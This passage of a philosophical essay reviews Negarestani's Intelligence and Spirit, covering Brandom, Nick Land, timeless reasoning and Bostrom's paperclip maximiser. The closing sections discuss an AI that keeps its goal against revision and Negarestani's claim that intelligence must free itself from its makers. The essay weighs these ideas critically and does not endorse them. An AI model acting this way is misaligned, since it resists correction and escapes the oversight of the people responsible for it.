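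Moynihan also thinks that Negarestani treats AI research the way Brandom's judge treats her precedents. On this reading, intelligence has been making itself artificial all along, and AI research makes that explicit. Moynihan argues that causes merely happen, whereas an ideal can be realised imperfectly or implicitly, so a process that we can describe as making something explicit must be unfolding for reasons. He contrasts this with Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, and concludes that AI research continues the rational project of the Enlightenment and that we are not free to drop it.

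Negarestani gave a more modest version at the launch. Alan Turing had imagined a child machine and was already thinking about mind as a whole. Later researchers settled for programs for particular tasks, and AGI researchers returned to the original ambition.

This is a fair account of Turing, who wrote down his reasons. But cheap chips and military funding also help to explain the research, and Moynihan's inference is unsafe. A skilful narrator can make almost any series of past events look like progress towards a goal, so that appearance doesn't show that anyone was pursuing the goal. Even if the research did have a rational history, we wouldn't be obliged to continue it, just as a judge may overrule a perfectly consistent line of precedents because it is unjust.

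### Whose history?

The same problem affects Brandom's procedure as a whole. It selects past uses that form a progressive sequence, so it will tend to find progress wherever anyone applies it. Coke's reading of Magna Carta suited the parliamentarians, who went on to win, but it was poor history. It largely leaves out the unfree peasants who gained little from the charter.

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar complaint about Brandom's 2019 book on Hegel, *A Spirit of Trust*, arguing that many of the theses Brandom attributes to Hegel really come from Wittgenstein, Sellars, Richard Rorty or Brandom himself. Negarestani at least admits to the practice. He said at the launch that he takes the critical parts of Hegel "heretically" and ignores the theology and the idea that history has a built-in goal.

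Negarestani directs his main reply to such critics at genealogists, who explain a belief by the interests that produced it and disregard the reasons for it. Brandom, in *Genealogy and Magnanimity*, quotes Hegel on the judge who finds ambition or a wish for happiness behind every deed. Hegel remarks that no action can escape such judgement, which suggests that judging this way is too easy. According to Le, Negarestani adds that if power corrupts all reasoning, it also corrupts the genealogist's.

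This is a good answer to someone who suspects everything, but it doesn't address the ordinary complaint that particular people left out particular facts. In court, the losing side has a lawyer who will bring up the case the judge would prefer to ignore, and there may be a right of appeal. Negarestani needs institutions like these, because a community can exchange reasons without hearing from the people it has excluded.

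In *Geist and Ge-Stell*, Bensusan (2020) worries instead that Negarestani's version of *Geist* commits him to norms that converge, and that this conflicts with the practice of reasoning. Courts do tend towards a single rule, since two courts can't enforce opposite rules about mirrors in the same street. But the judge who objected about whitewash improved the law by disagreeing with it. Negarestani could accept lasting disagreement, as long as each side still has to answer the other.

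*The philosophical disability of reason* criticises Negarestani's earlier writings for seeking a kind of mind with no continuity with human experience, history or mortality. *Intelligence and Spirit* is less open to this charge about history, because a mind that retraces how it came to think as it does must keep some connection with those who thought before it. The book remains open to the charge about mortality, because Negarestani maintains that death has no bearing on what thought needs (pp. 495–6).

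### The dispute with Nick Land

The philosopher Nick Land, who influenced Negarestani's first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), thinks that technology and capital, rather than people exchanging reasons, drive history and are producing an intelligence that will leave humans behind. According to Le, Land is the main target of *Intelligence and Spirit*, though Negarestani never names him there.

Negarestani did name Land at the launch. He argued that if capitalism is a natural drive towards greater intelligence, it doesn't need the political arrangements Land recommends. If it does need people to choose it, then agents are bringing about the acceleration after all. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a process can run through people's choices without any of them directing it, as when thousands of separate purchases push up a price. But Land also urges us to side with capital, and he should give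 us a reason to do so.

Le's defence draws on *Crypto-Current*, a book about bitcoin that Land was publishing in draft on his blog. Digital money is easy to copy, so any payment system has to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Banks do this by keeping the accounts, while bitcoin uses a shared ledger, the blockchain. Computers on the network compete to add transactions to it by solving mathematical puzzles that take a lot of computing power, and they reject any coin that its owner has already spent. Land concludes that a machine can separate the real from the counterfeit without a referee or debate. Le infers that reasoning in language is only one form of intelligence, and a fallible one.

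The ledger cleverly solves one problem, under rules that people wrote. It records that a coin has moved, but not whether someone tricked the owner into sending it. People also argue about these rules. In 2017, users disagreed about how large the ledger's blocks should be, and they split the currency into Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash.

Land's other main argument is that because you need intelligence to get whatever you want, intelligence is what everyone really wants, and particular goals are only means to it. This does not follow, just as builders needing hammers for every house does not mean that houses exist for the sake of hammers. An agent needs enough intelligence for its purposes, and if gaining more would take too many resources, it should stop there. Le does raise a problem for Negarestani, who also thinks that intelligence has to cultivate itself. Le says that even a mind that sets its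 own norms never chose the drive to improve itself. Negarestani can reply that such a mind may at least revise what it counts as an improvement.

Le makes a stronger point when he asks where the community comes from. The automaton learns to speak from two others that can already reason, so the model starts with a small society in place. Land prefers game theory, which tries to explain how agents with no reason to trust one another come to cooperate. Negarestani can accept such an explanation, because he separates how reasoning arose from what it does. He also begins to explain the origin of language in the sixth chapter, where the automata's noises settle into a small shared stock of sounds. That is still a long way from explaining how the first speakers became able to hold one another to a claim.

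Le also denies that Land treats capitalism as the end of history. Capital constantly scraps its own firms and methods, and Land attributes its survival to "its inventiveness in ways to kill itself". The market demonstrates what works, whether or not anyone agrees. But its test, which Land calls the "transcendental criterion", is never open to review. A judge can overrule both a decision and the principle behind it, whereas a market always replaces one firm with another on the same grounds. So in Negarestani's terms, capital has no history, even though its past is eventful.

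Moynihan makes a related objection to Land, that if we judge ideas only by whether they prevail, we can never say that the wrong one prevailed. Land would presumably answer that a test nobody can argue with is also one nobody can corrupt. That is a real advantage in checking whether someone has already spent a digital coin, but it helps less in deciding what kind of mind to build, because there people disagree mostly about which test to use.

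## Thinking from no particular time, and what it means for an artificial mind

People deciding what kind of mind to build will probably start from their own, including its place in time. Negarestani wants intelligence to work towards what Price calls a "view from nowhen", a description of reality that privileges no moment and no direction of time. The phrase plays on *The View from Nowhere* (1986), in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel asks how far anyone can describe the world independently of their own standpoint. Moynihan quotes Negarestani combining the two ideas to describe a project from "nowhere and nowhen" (p. 21).

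A railway timetable gives a rough idea of what he means. It lists a train that leaves York at 9.05 and reaches Leeds at 9.30, and it is equally accurate at any hour. Nothing on the page marks the present, and you can read the column upwards as easily as downwards. For a passenger on the platform, though, the train is late, or about to leave, or gone. If you know the timetable and when any passenger arrived, you can work out how things look to her. A view from nowhen would similarly explain why time seems as it does to each kind of creature, without treating any creature's experience as the standard.

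At the end of chapter 4, in a passage Moynihan quotes, Negarestani says that such a view never appears to us in time and that minds have to obtain it through history (p. 248). He returns to it in the last chapter, where, according to the forum overview *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, it allows self-consciousness to go beyond the experience of an individual or a species, towards something more collective (pp. 487–493). In the earlier paper, Negarestani presents it as a kind of growing up, after which we would no longer be afraid of being lost in time.

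### Three challenges

The paper ends by dividing the task into three challenges. One is to conceive of agents whose sense of time differs from ours. Negarestani suggests that, besides having different senses or memories, they might speak a language with different tenses. Hindi gives a small hint of how that could work, since the word *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow" and the verb shows which. If the verb didn't show this either, speakers would routinely say how far an event was from today and mention whether it was past or future only when that mattered.

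Such an agent could be only so strange, because it would be subject to the same increase in entropy as we are. If it confused earlier with later, it would prepare for events that had already happened. It might not experience time as flowing, but it would still need to distinguish what it could change from what it could only remember.

Another challenge is to explain our perspective on time without projecting it onto the world. Astronomers do something similar when they explain the sunrise by the earth's rotation. Their explanation doesn't include a rising sun, but it still predicts what you will see from any beach. By contrast, saying that the present seems to move because it does move only repeats the observation. Negarestani hopes a better model would also resolve puzzles about time, such as retrocausality, in which an effect comes before its cause.

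He also asks what we would gain in practice from an atemporal model, in the social sciences as well as in physics, but he gives no worked example. *Reza Negarestani’s Intelligence & Spirit* suggests a comparison that could supply one, with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe". Sidgwick argued that the mere fact that one moment comes before another is no reason to care more about either.

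Derek Parfit tested this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. He would much prefer to learn that he had the ten hours yesterday, and most people agree with him. From no particular time, however, ten hours of pain are worse than one, whenever they occur. Anyone who fully adopted that standpoint would have to hope for the one hour later today. That would be a large change in what people care about, and many would take it as a reason to distrust the standpoint.

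### What an artificial mind would share with us

Negarestani wants an AGI to have our abilities without our way of experiencing the world. The abilities he lists include threatening and plotting as well as negotiating and persuading.

Negarestani uses the term "soft parochialism" for reproducing these abilities and going no further. Because we describe them from inside our own kind of experience, we are likely to copy accidental features of that experience too. In a conversation with Mackay at the book's launch, he asked why on earth an AGI would want to make coffee that tastes good to humans.

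Negarestani calls the opposite mistake "hard parochialism". Hard parochialists think that intelligent behaviour is common in nature and that general intelligence is just a large enough accumulation of it, so they see no need to study what is distinctive about human thought. Negarestani thinks they have more in common than they realise with sceptics who say that only a living brain could think, because both groups have a narrow picture of the human being. The sceptics exaggerate human abilities so much that no machine could match them, while the hard parochialists reduce them to something almost anything could match.

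He also thinks that people who dismiss the human as a model often bring it back without noticing. A writer who scorns human reason may still imagine a superintelligence that gets bored waiting for our answers, though boredom is a very human trait. We need the very reasoning this writer rejects to catch such assumptions.

Negarestani therefore wants AGI research to run alongside a critique of human experience that proceeds in stages. Suppose we apply this critique to the length of the moment. We can hear a short musical phrase as a whole, but not a symphony. In the theoretical stage, we would conclude that a mind needs some span in which to join earlier notes to later ones, but that this span need not match ours. In the experimental stage, we would model agents with a span of an hour and find out which abilities they gained or lost. In the applied stage, we would build such an agent or extend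 our own span.

It may be hard to keep these stages apart. An agent that took in an hour at a time might be hopeless at catching a ball or following a conversation, and then we would have to reconsider what we had called an accident. We have only one clear example of a mind like ours to study, so we can't do much of the sorting before the experiments begin.

### Ends without a date

The view from nowhen also affects what a mind aims at. In his e-flux essay, parts of which he reused in the book, Negarestani distinguishes the thought of avoiding rotten food from the thought of staying healthy. Once you throw away a rotten fish, you can forget about it, but you never finish staying healthy. He calls the thought of health "time-general", because it doesn't belong to any particular moment, and the end "inexhaustible", because no action uses it up. He says intelligence acts *from* such ends and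 not merely towards them. Someone acting from the end of health might throw the fish away today and go for a walk tomorrow, both for the sake of health.

His ideal intelligence also keeps asking what a good life for it would be, and it may change its answer as it learns more about what it is. This leads him to replace Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In Negarestani's test, an intelligence has to conceive of something better than itself in every respect and then work to bring it about. Few humans would pass, since even teachers and parents don't usually hope that their students and children will be better than them in every respect.

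### History and the timeless

Negarestani calls mind a "project that takes time" (p. 296), yet he also gives it an "atemporal and atopic" vocation, one that belongs to no time or place (p. 468). Moynihan, who quotes both phrases, thinks the nature of rules explains how both can be true.

In chess, a bishop can't move straight up the board. You could physically push it there, but that wouldn't count as a move. Moynihan distinguishes what can physically happen from what the rules allow, and he thinks atemporality requires only the second kind of possibility. A rule still holds however often people break it, and it applies even to games that nobody will ever play. Similarly, learning to reason takes years, but whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on the date. When J. G. Fichte, a follower of Kant, shouts at the mountains that he is eternal, Moynihan likewise takes him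 to mean that his task could not be finished in any amount of time, not that he will live forever.

This removes the contradiction, but rules have histories too. Until the late fifteenth century, the queen in chess could move only one square diagonally. The timeless part therefore can't include any norm that Negarestani expects minds to revise. That leaves something like the demand to get things right, which a mind must accept before it can revise anything. This answer is sensible, and it makes the physics of time irrelevant, because the demand would be just as binding if the present really did move. A reader could therefore accept Moynihan's version of the view from nowhen and reject everything Negarestani says about Boltzmann.

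In the paper, Negarestani gives a more ambitious answer. He says that our perspective on time is a local expression of an absolute, atemporal reality, so our perspective is neither a complete illusion nor a guide to the whole. Boltzmann's comparison with up and down fits this well, since "down" in Lisbon and "down" in Auckland are different directions that depend on the same planet. Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019) finds traces of a metaphysics in the book's talk of nowhere and nowhen, and that metaphysics is more explicit in the paper.

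This answer goes well beyond his modest claim about time. If we can't learn from experience what time is like, we can't learn from it that reality is timeless either. Laws that work equally well in both directions of time don't show that reality is timeless, because they are still laws about what happens at different times. He also needs to explain what "expression" means. We can calculate which way is down at any point on the earth from how its mass is distributed, but he offers no comparable way to get from an atemporal reality to anyone's "now".

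An atemporal reality would still have a history. A map can show that a river is narrow near its source and wide near the sea, although nothing on the map flows. Similarly, a mind could be ignorant at one date and wiser at another, even if a complete description of the world used no tenses.

Progress is harder to account for, because it seems to need a direction as well as a difference. A mind's history, read backwards, is a story of steady forgetting. But some relations between ideas keep their direction whichever way you read the dates. You can use a corrected proof to explain what was wrong with a faulty one, but not the other way around. Negarestani may have had an order of this kind in mind when he said, in his launch conversation with Mackay, that only "the time of thought" can rebel against the temporality of experience. On that reading, a mind makes progress when the ideas that come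 later by its own clock also explain its earlier errors. It needs records of those errors, and therefore an entropy slope, but time itself doesn't need a direction.

### Lunev-Korobskii's doubts

In a 2026 review of the book, Lunev-Korobskii questions whether a standpoint outside every place and time is coherent. Such a standpoint would not be enough for an agent. However many scheduled times an agent knows, it also needs to know what time it is now to act on them. The philosopher John Perry made this point in 1979 with the example of a professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon but stays in his chair until he realises that it starts *now*. Negarestani can accept this, because in the paper he allows agents to use temporal concepts for practical purposes, provided they don't mistake them for features of the whole world. The view from nowhen is then coherent as a description that an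 agent uses, but not as its only one.

Lunev-Korobskii also asks how the programme would be put into practice. Negarestani says in his e-flux essay that anyone with a political project should be able to say what sort of good life they want to bring about, for what kind of subject, and exactly how. He doesn't say exactly how to carry out his own programme. His stages of critique give researchers a general order of work, but he doesn't specify which feature of experience to vary first or what result would show that a feature was accidental.

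Finally, Lunev-Korobskii worries that self-overcoming may become self-abolition. Suppose your office needs a German speaker. You could learn German, or you could lose your job to someone who already speaks it. The office gets its German speaker either way, but you improve only in the first case. Negarestani seems to have that case in mind when he writes about self-transformation. Yet in the e-flux essay he says that intelligence serves its true interest only if it brings about something better than itself, and that any species able to recognise the good must speed the arrival of this successor. He adds that we should keep cultivating existing minds, and he thinks the two tasks support each other, but he doesn't explain what to do if they conflict.

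### The paperclip machine

In an example that Bostrom made famous, a machine designed to make paperclips becomes so intelligent that it turns the whole planet, including the people, into paperclips. The thesis behind it, which he set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

Negarestani disagrees. Moynihan quotes him as saying that an artificial agent with the full range of human conceptual abilities can have "neither indelible norms nor fixed goals", even if its makers wired it to maximise paperclips (p. 397). Moynihan infers that fears about such machines are probably overwrought.

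The disagreement is partly about how to define intelligence. As Moynihan notes, Bostrom defines it as a capacity for instrumental reasoning, or working out how to achieve a given end. Negarestani reserves general intelligence for minds that can also question their ends. The paperclip machine doesn't qualify by his definition, but it would be no less dangerous.

Negarestani's inexhaustible ends don't exclude the machine either. Nobody ever finishes making as many paperclips as possible, and the machine could act from that end every day, much as we act from the wish to be healthy. Bostrom argues that even a mind that can revise its ends would usually have a reason not to. If the machine stopped wanting paperclips, it would make fewer of them, which would be a bad result judged by its current goal. Similarly, most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children and feel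 fine about it, although they can understand the offer perfectly well.

Negarestani's best reply would draw on his account of language. On that account, a machine can have the concept of a paperclip only if it belongs to a community that corrects its judgements. It is therefore used to giving reasons, and someone will eventually ask it what the paperclips are for. But a willingness to accept correction about facts doesn't automatically extend to ends. A poisoner, for example, will welcome correction about the dose and still intend to kill. Triple Ampersand lists how normative judgements emerge as one of the questions the book leaves open, and this reply needs an answer to it.

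Suppose Negarestani is right, though, and no sufficiently capable mind can keep a fixed goal. That would rule out the paperclip machine, but also a machine with the fixed goal of protecting people. In the e-flux essay, he accepts that recognising the good does not make an intelligence benevolent or malevolent, and he says that it must free itself from whoever made it. In a sentence from the book that Moynihan quotes (p. 403), he holds that any future intelligence will be subject to the constraints that make the world intelligible. But a machine could meet these conditions for thinking clearly and still do a great deal of harm.

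Researchers on AI alignment, who try to ensure that AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have to guard against an AI keeping a bad goal or losing a good one. The overview *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit* says that Negarestani's book doesn't engage with their arguments. It still suggests that the field could use a sense of value that goes beyond what is good for humans, especially if AI systems come to deserve moral consideration themselves. To answer Bostrom, though, Negarestani would have to show that such values could motivate a machine whose only goal had been to make paperclips.
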